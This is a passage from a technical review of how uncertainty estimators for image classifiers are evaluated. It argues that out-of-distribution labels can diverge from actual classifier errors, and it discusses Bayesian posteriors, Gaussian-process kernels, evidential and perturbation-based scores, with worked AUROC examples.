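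The rise was also uneven across images. The network recognised one cat at every brightness level but misclassified a frog in an unaltered image. A correct estimate of the network's zero-one risk for the cat image would have stayed low as the image was brightened.

Differences between classifiers can matter as much as differences between datasets. Averly and Chao measured the accuracy of several ImageNet classifiers on four sets of images of known classes. One was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The others were versions of CLIP, a model trained on a large and varied collection of images with captions, which can classify images when given only the names of the classes. These are results from 2023, in percent:

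| Classifier | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 35.5 | 60.6 | 22.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 50.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.8 | 59.6 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

ImageNetV2 contains photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's, but about a decade later. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains ImageNet classes in other styles. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its designers selected because a classifier had confidently got them wrong, so ResNet-50's score of zero doesn't measure how well it would do on an ordinary new source.

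The OOD label would be the same for every classifier in the table, but the risk of a wrong answer differs between them. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 gets 64% of the images wrong and the largest CLIP model gets 12% wrong. On ImageNet-A, their error rates are 100% and 29%, respectively. It's unclear whether these images count as OOD for CLIP, since its varied training data may have included drawings and other styles.

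A more obvious change in appearance doesn't always come with more errors. The largest CLIP model made more errors on ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs than on ImageNet-R's restyled objects. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which probably makes it easier. Still, it shows that one can't rank datasets by error rate from how unusual their images look.

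Scoring by the OOD label can therefore favour the less reliable classifier. For each classifier, Averly and Chao set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then measured how many shifted images it also accepted. On ImageNet-R, the threshold accepted 71.6% of images for ResNet-50 and 96.1% for the largest CLIP model, so ResNet-50 does better if the aim is to reject images from another source.

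But the accuracies above imply that ResNet-50 accepted at least 2.9 times as many wrong answers as the CLIP model. ResNet-50 classified only 36.2% of the images correctly, and at least 35.4% of them were both accepted and wrong. The CLIP model misclassified only 12.3%, so it accepted wrong answers on at most that share. The OOD label thus favours the classifier that accepted more errors.

Corruption also reduces performance outside image classification. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that common corruptions significantly reduced the performance of multi-component systems for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue. However, not every component's OOD or uncertainty score correlated strongly with errors in the system's final output. A corruption can affect one component without causing an error in the final output,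 so a test of one component should measure errors in that output.

### A hundred ordinary inputs and a hundred shifted ones

A small example shows what the OOD test does when shifted inputs are riskier on average but the classifier still gets many of them right. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 in-distribution inputs wrong and 40 of 100 shifted inputs wrong. An "error marker" gives each wrong answer a score of 1 and each right answer a score of 0. A "source marker" gives each shifted input a 1 and each in-distribution input a 0. Their AUROCs are:

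| Score | Against the OOD label | Against the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error marker | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Source marker | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.60 is the probability that the error marker scores a random shifted input higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. The shifted input scores higher if the classifier gets it wrong and the other one right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The scores tie if both answers are wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08) or both are right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.56/2 = 0.60.

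The AUROC of 0.62 comes from comparing each of the 60 wrong answers with each of the 140 right ones, which gives 8,400 pairs. The source marker scores the wrong answer higher in the 40 × 80 = 3,200 pairs where the wrong answer belongs to a shifted input and the right answer to an in-distribution input. It ties in the 40 × 60 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 pairs where both inputs come from the same source. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000)/8,400, or about 0.62.

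The source marker scores perfectly on the OOD test, although it misses 20 of the 60 errors and flags 60 right answers. The error marker, which flags every error and nothing else, does only slightly better than chance on the same test. An estimator could improve its OOD result by raising its uncertainty scores on shifted inputs that the classifier gets right, but this would make it worse at identifying errors.

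The error marker's result against the OOD label depends only on the two error rates. If $e_{\text{shift}}$ is the error rate on shifted inputs and $e_{\text{ID}}$ the rate on in-distribution inputs, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{e_{\text{shift}}-e_{\text{ID}}}{2}$$

If the rates are equal, a perfect error marker gets 0.5. If the classifier gets only 10 of the 100 shifted inputs wrong, it gets 0.45, which looks worse than guessing. For the network that Guérin and colleagues tested on brightened images, with its error rate of 6.3% on unaltered images, the formula gives:

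| Added images | Error rate | AUROC of the error marker |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 19.6% | 0.57 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 44.8% | 0.69 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 62.1% | 0.78 |
| New classes only | 100% | 0.97 |

The formula also applies to perturbation detection that compares each image with one damaged copy. The error marker rises when damage turns a right answer into a wrong one, falls when it does the reverse, and otherwise stays the same, which counts as a tie. Averaging over the images gives the same expression, with the error rate on the damaged copies in place of $e_{\text{shift}}$.

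The error marker gives the exact zero-one risk of an answer only when each input has one clear label, so that the risk is either 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the inputs are ambiguous, and every in-distribution answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and every shifted answer a 40% chance. An exact estimator would then report 0.2 and 0.4, and its AUROC against the OOD label would be 1.00. The OOD test penalises a correct estimator only when some in-distribution inputs are at least as risky as some shifted ones. This is the case in most image datasets, since they contain both easy and hard pictures.

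### Labelling inputs by the model's own failures

One response is to keep the unfamiliar inputs in the test but change what counts as a positive case. Guérin and colleagues were interested in runtime monitors, components that check a network during use and reject unsafe predictions. They argue that such a monitor should catch wrong answers, and that researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for this. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

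$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. Anything outside this set is "out of model scope". In the terms used for uncertainty estimators, this is selective prediction on a test set that includes unfamiliar or damaged inputs.

To see how much the two labels differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a monitor that rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution one. They used two networks for each of the training sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each training set had nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

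For new classes, the perfect OOD monitor had a median recall below 0.93, so in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were all on ordinary test images, and every input it rejected was one the network had got wrong. With the other two kinds of OOD set, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many inputs the network had answered correctly.

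The share of errors that an OOD monitor catches depends on how many OOD inputs the test contains. For the network that misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a perfect OOD monitor would catch 94% of the errors if the test had as many pictures of new classes as ordinary ones. With one such picture for every ten ordinary ones, it would catch 1/(1 + 10 × 0.063), or 61%. A deployed classifier may rarely encounter a new class, so a benchmark with equal numbers can greatly overstate the protection OOD detection provides.

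Averly and Chao independently proposed much the same label. Under their "model-specific" definition, an input should be accepted if the deployed classifier gets it right and rejected if the classifier gets it wrong, whatever its source. An input from a new class gets the same label as in ordinary OOD detection, but the label for a sketch of a known class depends on the classifier's answer. They found it hardest to separate shifted images that the classifier got right from ordinary images that it got wrong, which are the two groups on which the OOD label and the failure-based label disagree.

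Others have since adopted this approach. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of distribution. It also notes that the training data, which is in-distribution by any standard, usually contains some images the classifier gets wrong.

This affects how people should build monitors as well as how they test them. Many monitors learn what "safe" inputs look like from the whole training set, including images that the network misclassifies. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers removed the misclassified images before fitting one monitor, which took almost no extra work, its average recall of errors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about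 0.68.

Failure-based labels have drawbacks that OOD labels avoid. Someone must label photographs from a new source with the correct answers before anyone can tell which predictions failed. Failure-based labels also change with the classifier. ResNet-50 misclassifies every image in ImageNet-A, but the largest CLIP model misclassifies fewer than a third, so AUROCs for the two classifiers describe different tests. Under heavy corruption, it may also be unclear whether a prediction is wrong. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their brightest images, originally of a dog, still counts as a dog.

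*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) objects that the model-specific definition reveals problems with existing detectors without offering a solution. This seems misplaced as a criticism of a test, because a test can be useful even if no method passes it. But knowing which benchmark inputs a classifier got wrong doesn't make such inputs any easier to recognise when the classifier is in use.

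### Caution without errors

The best defence of the OOD label is that a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input without anyone having good reason to trust it. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test scans from one hospital wrong. This is good evidence that its error rate there is between about 4% and 7%. We have no such evidence for a second hospital. Even if the classifier got the first three scans from the second hospital right, its error rate there could be very high, because a classifier that is wrong 63% of the time still gets three in a row right about 5% of the time.

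On this view, the score should reflect how well the evidence supports a prediction, and caution wasn't necessarily a mistake if the prediction turns out to be correct. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, use the term "epistemic uncertainty" in roughly this way, for gaps in the training data. In their example, a network trained on pictures of clothing classified an item with 94% confidence, although hardly any of the training pictures resembled it.

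They separate such gaps from ambiguous inputs and from models that are too simple for the task, because each calls for a different response. More training data helps with a gap, but for an ambiguous input it's better to let the system abstain, and a model that is too simple needs replacing. A label that records only whether the answer was wrong doesn't distinguish between these causes. The OOD label is a rough attempt to pick out the gaps.

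Detecting unfamiliar inputs may also serve purposes other than preventing errors. Yang and colleagues note that detecting new classes helps systems that keep learning, since someone has to notice a new kind of object before adding it to the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, mentions a definition that includes inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under that definition, whether to reject an input is partly the designer's decision.

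Aviation has formal rules of this kind. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Such a system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain places, weather and times of day. They treat an image from outside this domain as a threat because it could cause a failure, but they accept that the model may handle it correctly.

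However, they propose separate kinds of monitor for the operational design domain, for inputs that differ from the training data, and for signs that the model is failing, rather than a single score for every threat. Some of this checking doesn't require an uncertainty score, because position or weather data can show that a flight has left its permitted conditions.

The defence therefore supports using OOD labels to test scores meant to detect a lack of evidence. It gives less support to using them to test predictive entropy, which people usually read as the chance that the answer is wrong. It also doesn't justify treating every new source alike. A label based only on the source gives ImageNetV2 the same value as a set of drawings, even though ImageNetV2's photographs are similar to ImageNet's and leave a much smaller gap in the evidence.

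### Reporting the error rate

Researchers can check the assumption by reporting the error rate for every OOD set and every perturbation strength, next to the error rate on the original test set. Most perturbations require no new labels, because the original ones still apply. For images of familiar classes from a new source, labelling a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

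When inputs are perturbed, it helps to count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 sharp photographs wrong and 104 wrong after a mild blur. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, the rise of four is no evidence of harm, because a difference at least this large would appear about 69% of the time if each of the 56 changes were equally likely to go either way.

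Levels like this one should not count towards the main result, because a good estimator's scores should stay about the same. These levels are still useful as a separate test for false alarms.

When error rises by different amounts at different perturbation levels, the experimenter can give more weight to the levels where it rises most. Error rates on the three sets of brightened CIFAR-10 images are 13.3, 38.5 and 55.8 percentage points higher than on the originals, so weights proportional to these increases would be about 12%, 36% and 52%. For a rank correlation, the experimenter could order the perturbed sets by error rate instead of nominal strength, and treat sets with similar error rates as tied.

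Guérin and colleagues discuss a simpler rule, which calls a set OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user chooses. With a threshold of 80%, the images at a brightness factor of 2 would narrowly count as in-distribution, but at 85% they would be OOD. The rule is clear once someone has chosen the threshold, but it applies to whole sets and can't identify which individual images are risky.

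Evaluations should also report error rates separately for each method if the methods make different predictions. If an ensemble stays accurate on blurred images and a single network doesn't, the ensemble's uncertainty need not rise as much.

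## Should a correct uncertainty estimate be expected to pass, and does passing show that it is correct?

Even if an experimenter has checked that the unfamiliar or damaged inputs in a test are riskier, an estimator that fails the test may still be correct, depending on what counts as a correct estimate. One standard is the risk of the prediction. Another, common in work on Bayesian networks, is the posterior, the distribution over possible models that follows from a starting distribution (the prior) and the training data. An estimator can compute the posterior exactly and still give a low uncertainty score to an input unlike anything in the training data.

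### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives an example that D'Angelo and Henning took up in a longer paper. A model contains only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which make different predictions for every possible input. The training inputs come from a limited range, and $g$ generates the outcomes. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on $g$, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes far from the training data as well as near it.

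For instance, let the two hypotheses be curves that lie one unit apart everywhere, and let the outcomes scatter around the true curve, $g$, with a standard deviation of 1. If both curves start out equally plausible, the odds in favour of $g$ after 20 observations are typically about 22,000 to 1. The posterior standard deviation of the curve's height is then about 0.007, both in the middle of the training data and a thousand units away. Because this score is the same for every input, its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.5. Yet the posterior is exact, and if $g$ holds everywhere, the low uncertainty also matches the actual risk.

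The argument depends largely on that "if". D'Angelo and Henning assume that the model family contains the truth, and they point out that the true relationship exists only for inputs that the training source can produce. If a digit classifier is given a picture of a shirt, no digit is the right answer. A posterior that stays confident about the shirt still follows correctly from the assumption, but the assumption no longer holds for that input.

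Their second example is closer to ordinary modelling. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine curve with a general-purpose prior and with a prior that favours periodic curves. Only the general-purpose model became uncertain outside the range of the data. The periodic model predicted withheld points better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, although both figures varied considerably. Knowledge that helps a model extrapolate also reduces its uncertainty there, so improving a model's predictions can make it worse at OOD detection.

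### Why distance matters for some models only

A neural network can represent far more than two hypotheses, so those that fit the training data might be expected to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning tested this without relying on approximations by using the link between wide networks and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves, and its kernel $k(x,x')$ determines how strongly the curve's values at two inputs vary together. Under suitable priors, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, with a kernel that depends on the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function in each unit). For regression, the posterior then has an exact formula.

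The best-known kernel is the RBF, or squared exponential, which depends only on the distance between two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big)$$

The length scale $l$ sets how quickly the influence of a training point fades. For a new input $x_*$ and training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the posterior variance is

$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

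where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, which is 1 everywhere for the RBF kernel. The sum is the reduction due to the data, and a training point contributes to it only if it is close to $x_*$. With a single training point at 0, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 one unit away and above 0.999 three units away. The uncertainty therefore roughly mirrors the density of the training data.

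Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, have a different kernel, which depends on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them. In a simplified network without offsets, doubling the input doubles the output whatever the weights, so data that determine the output at $x$ also determine it at $100x$. The networks in the paper have offsets, which weakens this dependence. But their uncertainty before training still varies across inputs, and their kernel values don't track distance, so the argument that links the RBF kernel to data density doesn't apply.

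The experiments agreed with this analysis. D'Angelo and Henning trained on 20 points in two clusters on a plane. With the RBF kernel, the uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere, but with an infinitely wide ReLU network it didn't follow the clusters. For networks of finite width, they sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method whose samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Networks of moderate width already behaved much like the infinitely wide ones. When the training points formed two concentric rings, the ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

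These were small problems that the researchers judged from plots. On images, the advantage of the RBF kernel disappeared. They trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits and used the other eight digits, or pictures of clothing, as OOD inputs. The AUROCs, averaged over five pairs of digits, were:

| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
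| RBF, length scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a poor guide to what they show. Some OOD images were closer to a training digit than some test digits were, and no length scale could correctly separate all of them. Being uncertain far from the data is useful only if the distance reflects differences relevant to the task.

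### A benchmark for approximations

Researchers who propose a new way of approximating the posterior often report how well it detects OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning object that this creates a "false impression" that the true posterior is a good OOD detector. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on a benchmark, a higher AUROC can't show that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior. In the example with two hypotheses, the exact posterior has an AUROC of 0.5, so any approximation that reached 0.9 would have to be a poor approximation.

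Such comparisons also usually vary only the approximation and keep the architecture and prior fixed, so they miss the effect of the prior. That effect can be large. In one experiment, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different.

HMC on larger networks gives a more direct, though imperfect, view of what the posterior does on benchmarks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a residual network for CIFAR-10. HMC detected CIFAR-100 and SVHN images as out-of-distribution better than a deep ensemble did. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, it did worse than every other method they compared, including a single ordinary network. In a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov and other colleagues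 used smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and again found that Bayesian networks were not robust to corruption, or to a change in the source of the images.

An exact posterior can be fragile in this way because the training data may not constrain every weight. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is as wide as their prior, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero. Noise in that corner then disturbs the Bayesian network's predictions far more than the ordinary network's, even though the posterior correctly reflects the lack of information about those weights in the data.

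HMC itself may not have reached the exact posterior. If it had, separate runs would make nearly the same predictions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared such runs for the same type of network. The runs agreed on 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% of the images in some other datasets. Under the strongest corruptions, accuracy differed between runs by up to 8%, and one of the three runs was less robust to every corruption than the other two. HMC may therefore approximate the posterior least well on the inputs that these tests use.

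### Which label fits, or where the input came from

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends these doubts from Bayesian methods to any classifier trained only on known classes. Such a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, and its training did not require it to learn whether an input came from outside the training distribution.

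A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because it had never needed to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. In another experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

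High uncertainty can also be reasonable for in-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so more than one label is defensible. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the network's outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A high uncertainty score for a photograph with several valid labels and a low score for a dog that the network calls a truck both count as failures of OOD detection. The high score can be correct, but the low score is a mistake under the standard of risk because the network's answer is certain to be wrong.

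Confident mistakes of this kind appear to be common. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD sets for ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. On average, the maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images, and three related scores accepted more than 60%. Accepting some of these images may have been correct. Li and colleagues single out the "striped" class of Textures, one of the three sets, on which every output-based score performed at about chance level. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that those stripes often belong to zebras, a known class.

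A similar doubt applies to their result on text. They used a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the classifier accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia text. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the classifier could have labelled many of its pairs correctly.

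### More data and larger models

Li and colleagues argue against relying on disagreement between models to detect the unfamiliar dogs that a single network's confidence misses. In their thought experiment, a Bayesian classifier sees unlimited images of its known classes, and its posterior narrows to a single model. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero, but unfamiliar inputs still exist, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right quantity for detecting them. They apply the same argument to deep ensembles but don't test any.

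Their experiment used a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed features, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. However, a single layer is the most favorable case for their argument, because it has few weights for the data to determine.

More flexible models can behave differently. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the range of the training source may persist even with unlimited data. With the RBF kernel and the settings used above, even a million noisy observations between 0 and 1 would leave the variance at an input of 10 almost unchanged. Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes far from the training data depends on how much the prior allows the data to imply about distant inputs. Two hypotheses or a single layer are extreme cases.

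Li and colleagues found that larger models help but don't close the gap. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at OOD detection. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, but that set consists of ImageNet-21K images, so these networks had already been trained on its classes.

The researchers estimated how much information the features contain for separating known from OOD images by training a linear classifier on them with the OOD labels. The classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95, even with features from their largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining gap to perfect separation "irreducible", which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better.

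They also found that keeping only the feature directions that best separated one OOD set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set lowered its performance on others, so choosing them properly requires knowing what OOD data the detector will encounter.

### Passing for the wrong reason

An estimator can also do well on a test without being correct. The ReLU kernel in the table above separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.995. But D'Angelo and Henning searched flat slices of image space for the points where it was least uncertain, and found images that barely looked like digits. An OOD set covers only a tiny part of what lies outside the training data. D'Angelo and Henning suggest a test that generates inputs for which the model is certain and checks whether they resemble the training data.

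A worse model can even get a higher AUROC than a perfect one. Li and colleagues describe training data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data that follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each number is scored by how improbable it is under a model of the training data. The exact model, centred at 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred at −3 fits the training data very badly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because it gives higher scores to larger numbers and the OOD data happen to be larger. If the OOD data were centred at −2, the same model's AUROC would be 0.08. The researchers found a similar pattern with the features of an ImageNet network, where making a statistical model of the features less accurate steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

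Some methods learn the test directly. In outlier exposure, the network trains on an additional set of outliers, for which the loss rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),y_u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss, $y_u$ is the uniform distribution and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it got better at detecting most of the OOD sets with new classes, though not MNIST, but its accuracy on known classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. It had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

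The benefit also depends on which outliers the network has seen. In a related experiment, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice. A good result on bottles would therefore be poor evidence that the network recognises unfamiliar things in general.

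Distance scores have a different limitation in that they needn't contain any information about errors. If we rearrange the output labels of a classifier with a 5% error rate so that every class gets the wrong name, the error rate rises to at least 95%, but every image's Mahalanobis score stays the same because the detector uses only the features. Similarly, the variance formula of the Gaussian process contains the training inputs but none of the outcomes, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, replacing all the outcomes with random numbers wouldn't change the AUROC for OOD detection.

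### What evidential methods learn

Evidential networks for classification usually output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Its mean is the prediction, and its spread is supposed to be the epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) question whether these methods really quantify uncertainty in a paper titled *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*

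A two-class example shows one reason for doubt. Suppose a network can output either of these distributions for the same picture:

| Dirichlet parameters (cat, dog) | Mean probability of "cat" | Standard deviation | Log loss if cat | Log loss if dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| (90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

The first expresses about three times as much epistemic uncertainty as the second, but their mean predictions have the same log loss whatever the picture shows. Training on a dataset with one label per picture therefore favours neither. If the loss is instead averaged over the distribution, it is always lower for a narrower spread with the same mean, however little data there is.

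Something other than the labels then has to set the spread, such as an extra penalty in the training objective. If that penalty favors a wide spread on a set of outliers, the network will probably do well on OOD tests with similar inputs, for the same reason as with outlier exposure. The result shows that the penalty worked, but not that the spread measures how much evidence the network has.

### Scores made from perturbations

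Perturbation tests raise a similar problem when the estimator works by perturbing inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studied a score computed by applying six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, weak blur and JPEG compression. The score is high when the predicted label stays the same and the confidence barely changes. Common perturbation benchmarks include most of these changes, so the test and the estimator can use almost the same perturbations.

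An overlap between the estimator's own perturbations and the test's corruptions could raise the estimator's score, especially if its designers tune it on the same corruptions, but it could also lower the score. An image that has already gone through heavy JPEG compression changes little when compressed again, so its prediction may look more stable than that of the undamaged image. In both cases, the test result would partly reflect how the two image operations interact.

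When Kalita and Singh used actual errors as the reference on undamaged images, consistency added little. For networks with fixed features and a newly trained last layer, it detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the maximum softmax probability. For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, consistency was also worse, but by only 0.016. Consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

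They explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the network's raw outputs, and let $\Delta$ be the change in those outputs when the image is perturbed. The predicted label can change only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

If the raw outputs for the top two classes are 4 and 1, the lead is 3, and the outputs must move by at least 2.12 to change the prediction. The lead is already known from the undamaged image, so consistency can add information only if the outputs move more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead. Among images with similar leads, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

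Stability can also be misleading in itself. On a set of retinal scans, four networks were right on only 62% to 65% of the images but kept the same prediction in 91% to 93% of the perturbed copies. (One of the six changes had no effect on these small images, which raises the second figure a little.)

Consistency was more useful where the confidence was misleading. Under noise it added information beyond the lead, but not under kinds of shift that were missing from the training data. It also separated ordinary images from adversarial ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

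### Building distance into the model

One reply to these objections is that uncertainty far from the data can be a design goal. Someone who wants a model to become less certain with distance from the data can choose a prior with that property, and an OOD test then checks whether the approximation has preserved it. D'Angelo and Henning identify two suitable designs, networks with a cosine activation and networks whose units respond to distance from a centre. Both have kernels related to the RBF kernel when they are very wide.

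Both designs have limits. The distance-based network's uncertainty falls again for inputs very far from the origin, unless its centres are widely spread. In the digit-image tests, the cosine networks did about as well as the ReLU network on other digits and slightly worse on clothing, with AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.993.

Another approach is to choose ordinary weights so that the network imitates a desired Gaussian process. But the methods they reviewed enforce this only on inputs chosen in advance, and it is difficult to anticipate which inputs will be unfamiliar. Distance-aware designs make it reasonable to expect a pass, but someone still has to show that the chosen distance is related to risk.

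### Bayesian gains on small training sets

Another reply is empirical. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, argue that Bayesian methods should help most when data are scarce, because ordinary networks then overfit and become too confident. They compared the entropy of an ordinary network with two scores from an approximate Bayesian network. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four OOD sets:

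| Training data | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, predictive entropy | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST digits | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 MNIST digits | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

On MNIST, the Bayesian advantage in predictive entropy shrinks from 0.39 to 0.16 as the training set grows, which fits with epistemic uncertainty mattering less when there is more data. But the Bayesian scores themselves improve, and this counts against Li and colleagues' broader claim that Bayesian methods get worse at OOD detection with more data from the known classes, at least for training sets of this size.

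The results are weaker support for the idea that a faithful posterior passes OOD tests. With 500 digits, the Bayesian network also classified more accurately (93% against 84%), so some of its advantage may come from better predictions. For MNIST, Raina and Schmah also gave the prior a tenth of its normal weight during training, so the network wasn't trained to approximate the exact posterior.

On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, predictive entropy barely improved. Mutual information, the score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did much worse than the ordinary network's entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to their simple prior, which is consistent with the argument that OOD results depend as much on the prior as on the quality of the inference.

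### Judging an estimator by its use

Someone choosing an estimator may not care whether it matches a posterior. A hospital that wants to catch scans of the wrong body part can reasonably pick the detector with the best AUROC on such scans. For this purpose, it doesn't matter if the detector was trained on outliers or if its scores don't help predict the classifier's errors, provided that the test scans are like the ones the hospital will receive.

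For other uses, passing would be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to cope with noisy images or images from another hospital, and that flagging these images is no substitute for coping with them. Designers build image networks so that their predictions change little under small shifts and similar alterations. Using those predictions to detect such alterations works against this design.

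Kalita and Singh's advice also depends on the situation. They recommend ordinary confidence, or the top class's lead over the runner-up, for finding errors on clean data, and consistency checks only where confidence is known to be corrupted. On this view, a perturbation test is informative if the expected corruptions resemble those in the test and if someone would want the system to report more uncertainty when they occur.

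## Do different reference signals favour the same estimators?

Different reference signals favour different estimators, so the result of a comparison depends on which signal researchers use. In large comparisons, methods that are good at recognising corrupted or unfamiliar images are often mediocre or worse at recognising wrong answers, and the classifier's own confidence is hard to improve on for detecting errors.

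### Nineteen methods and thirteen tasks

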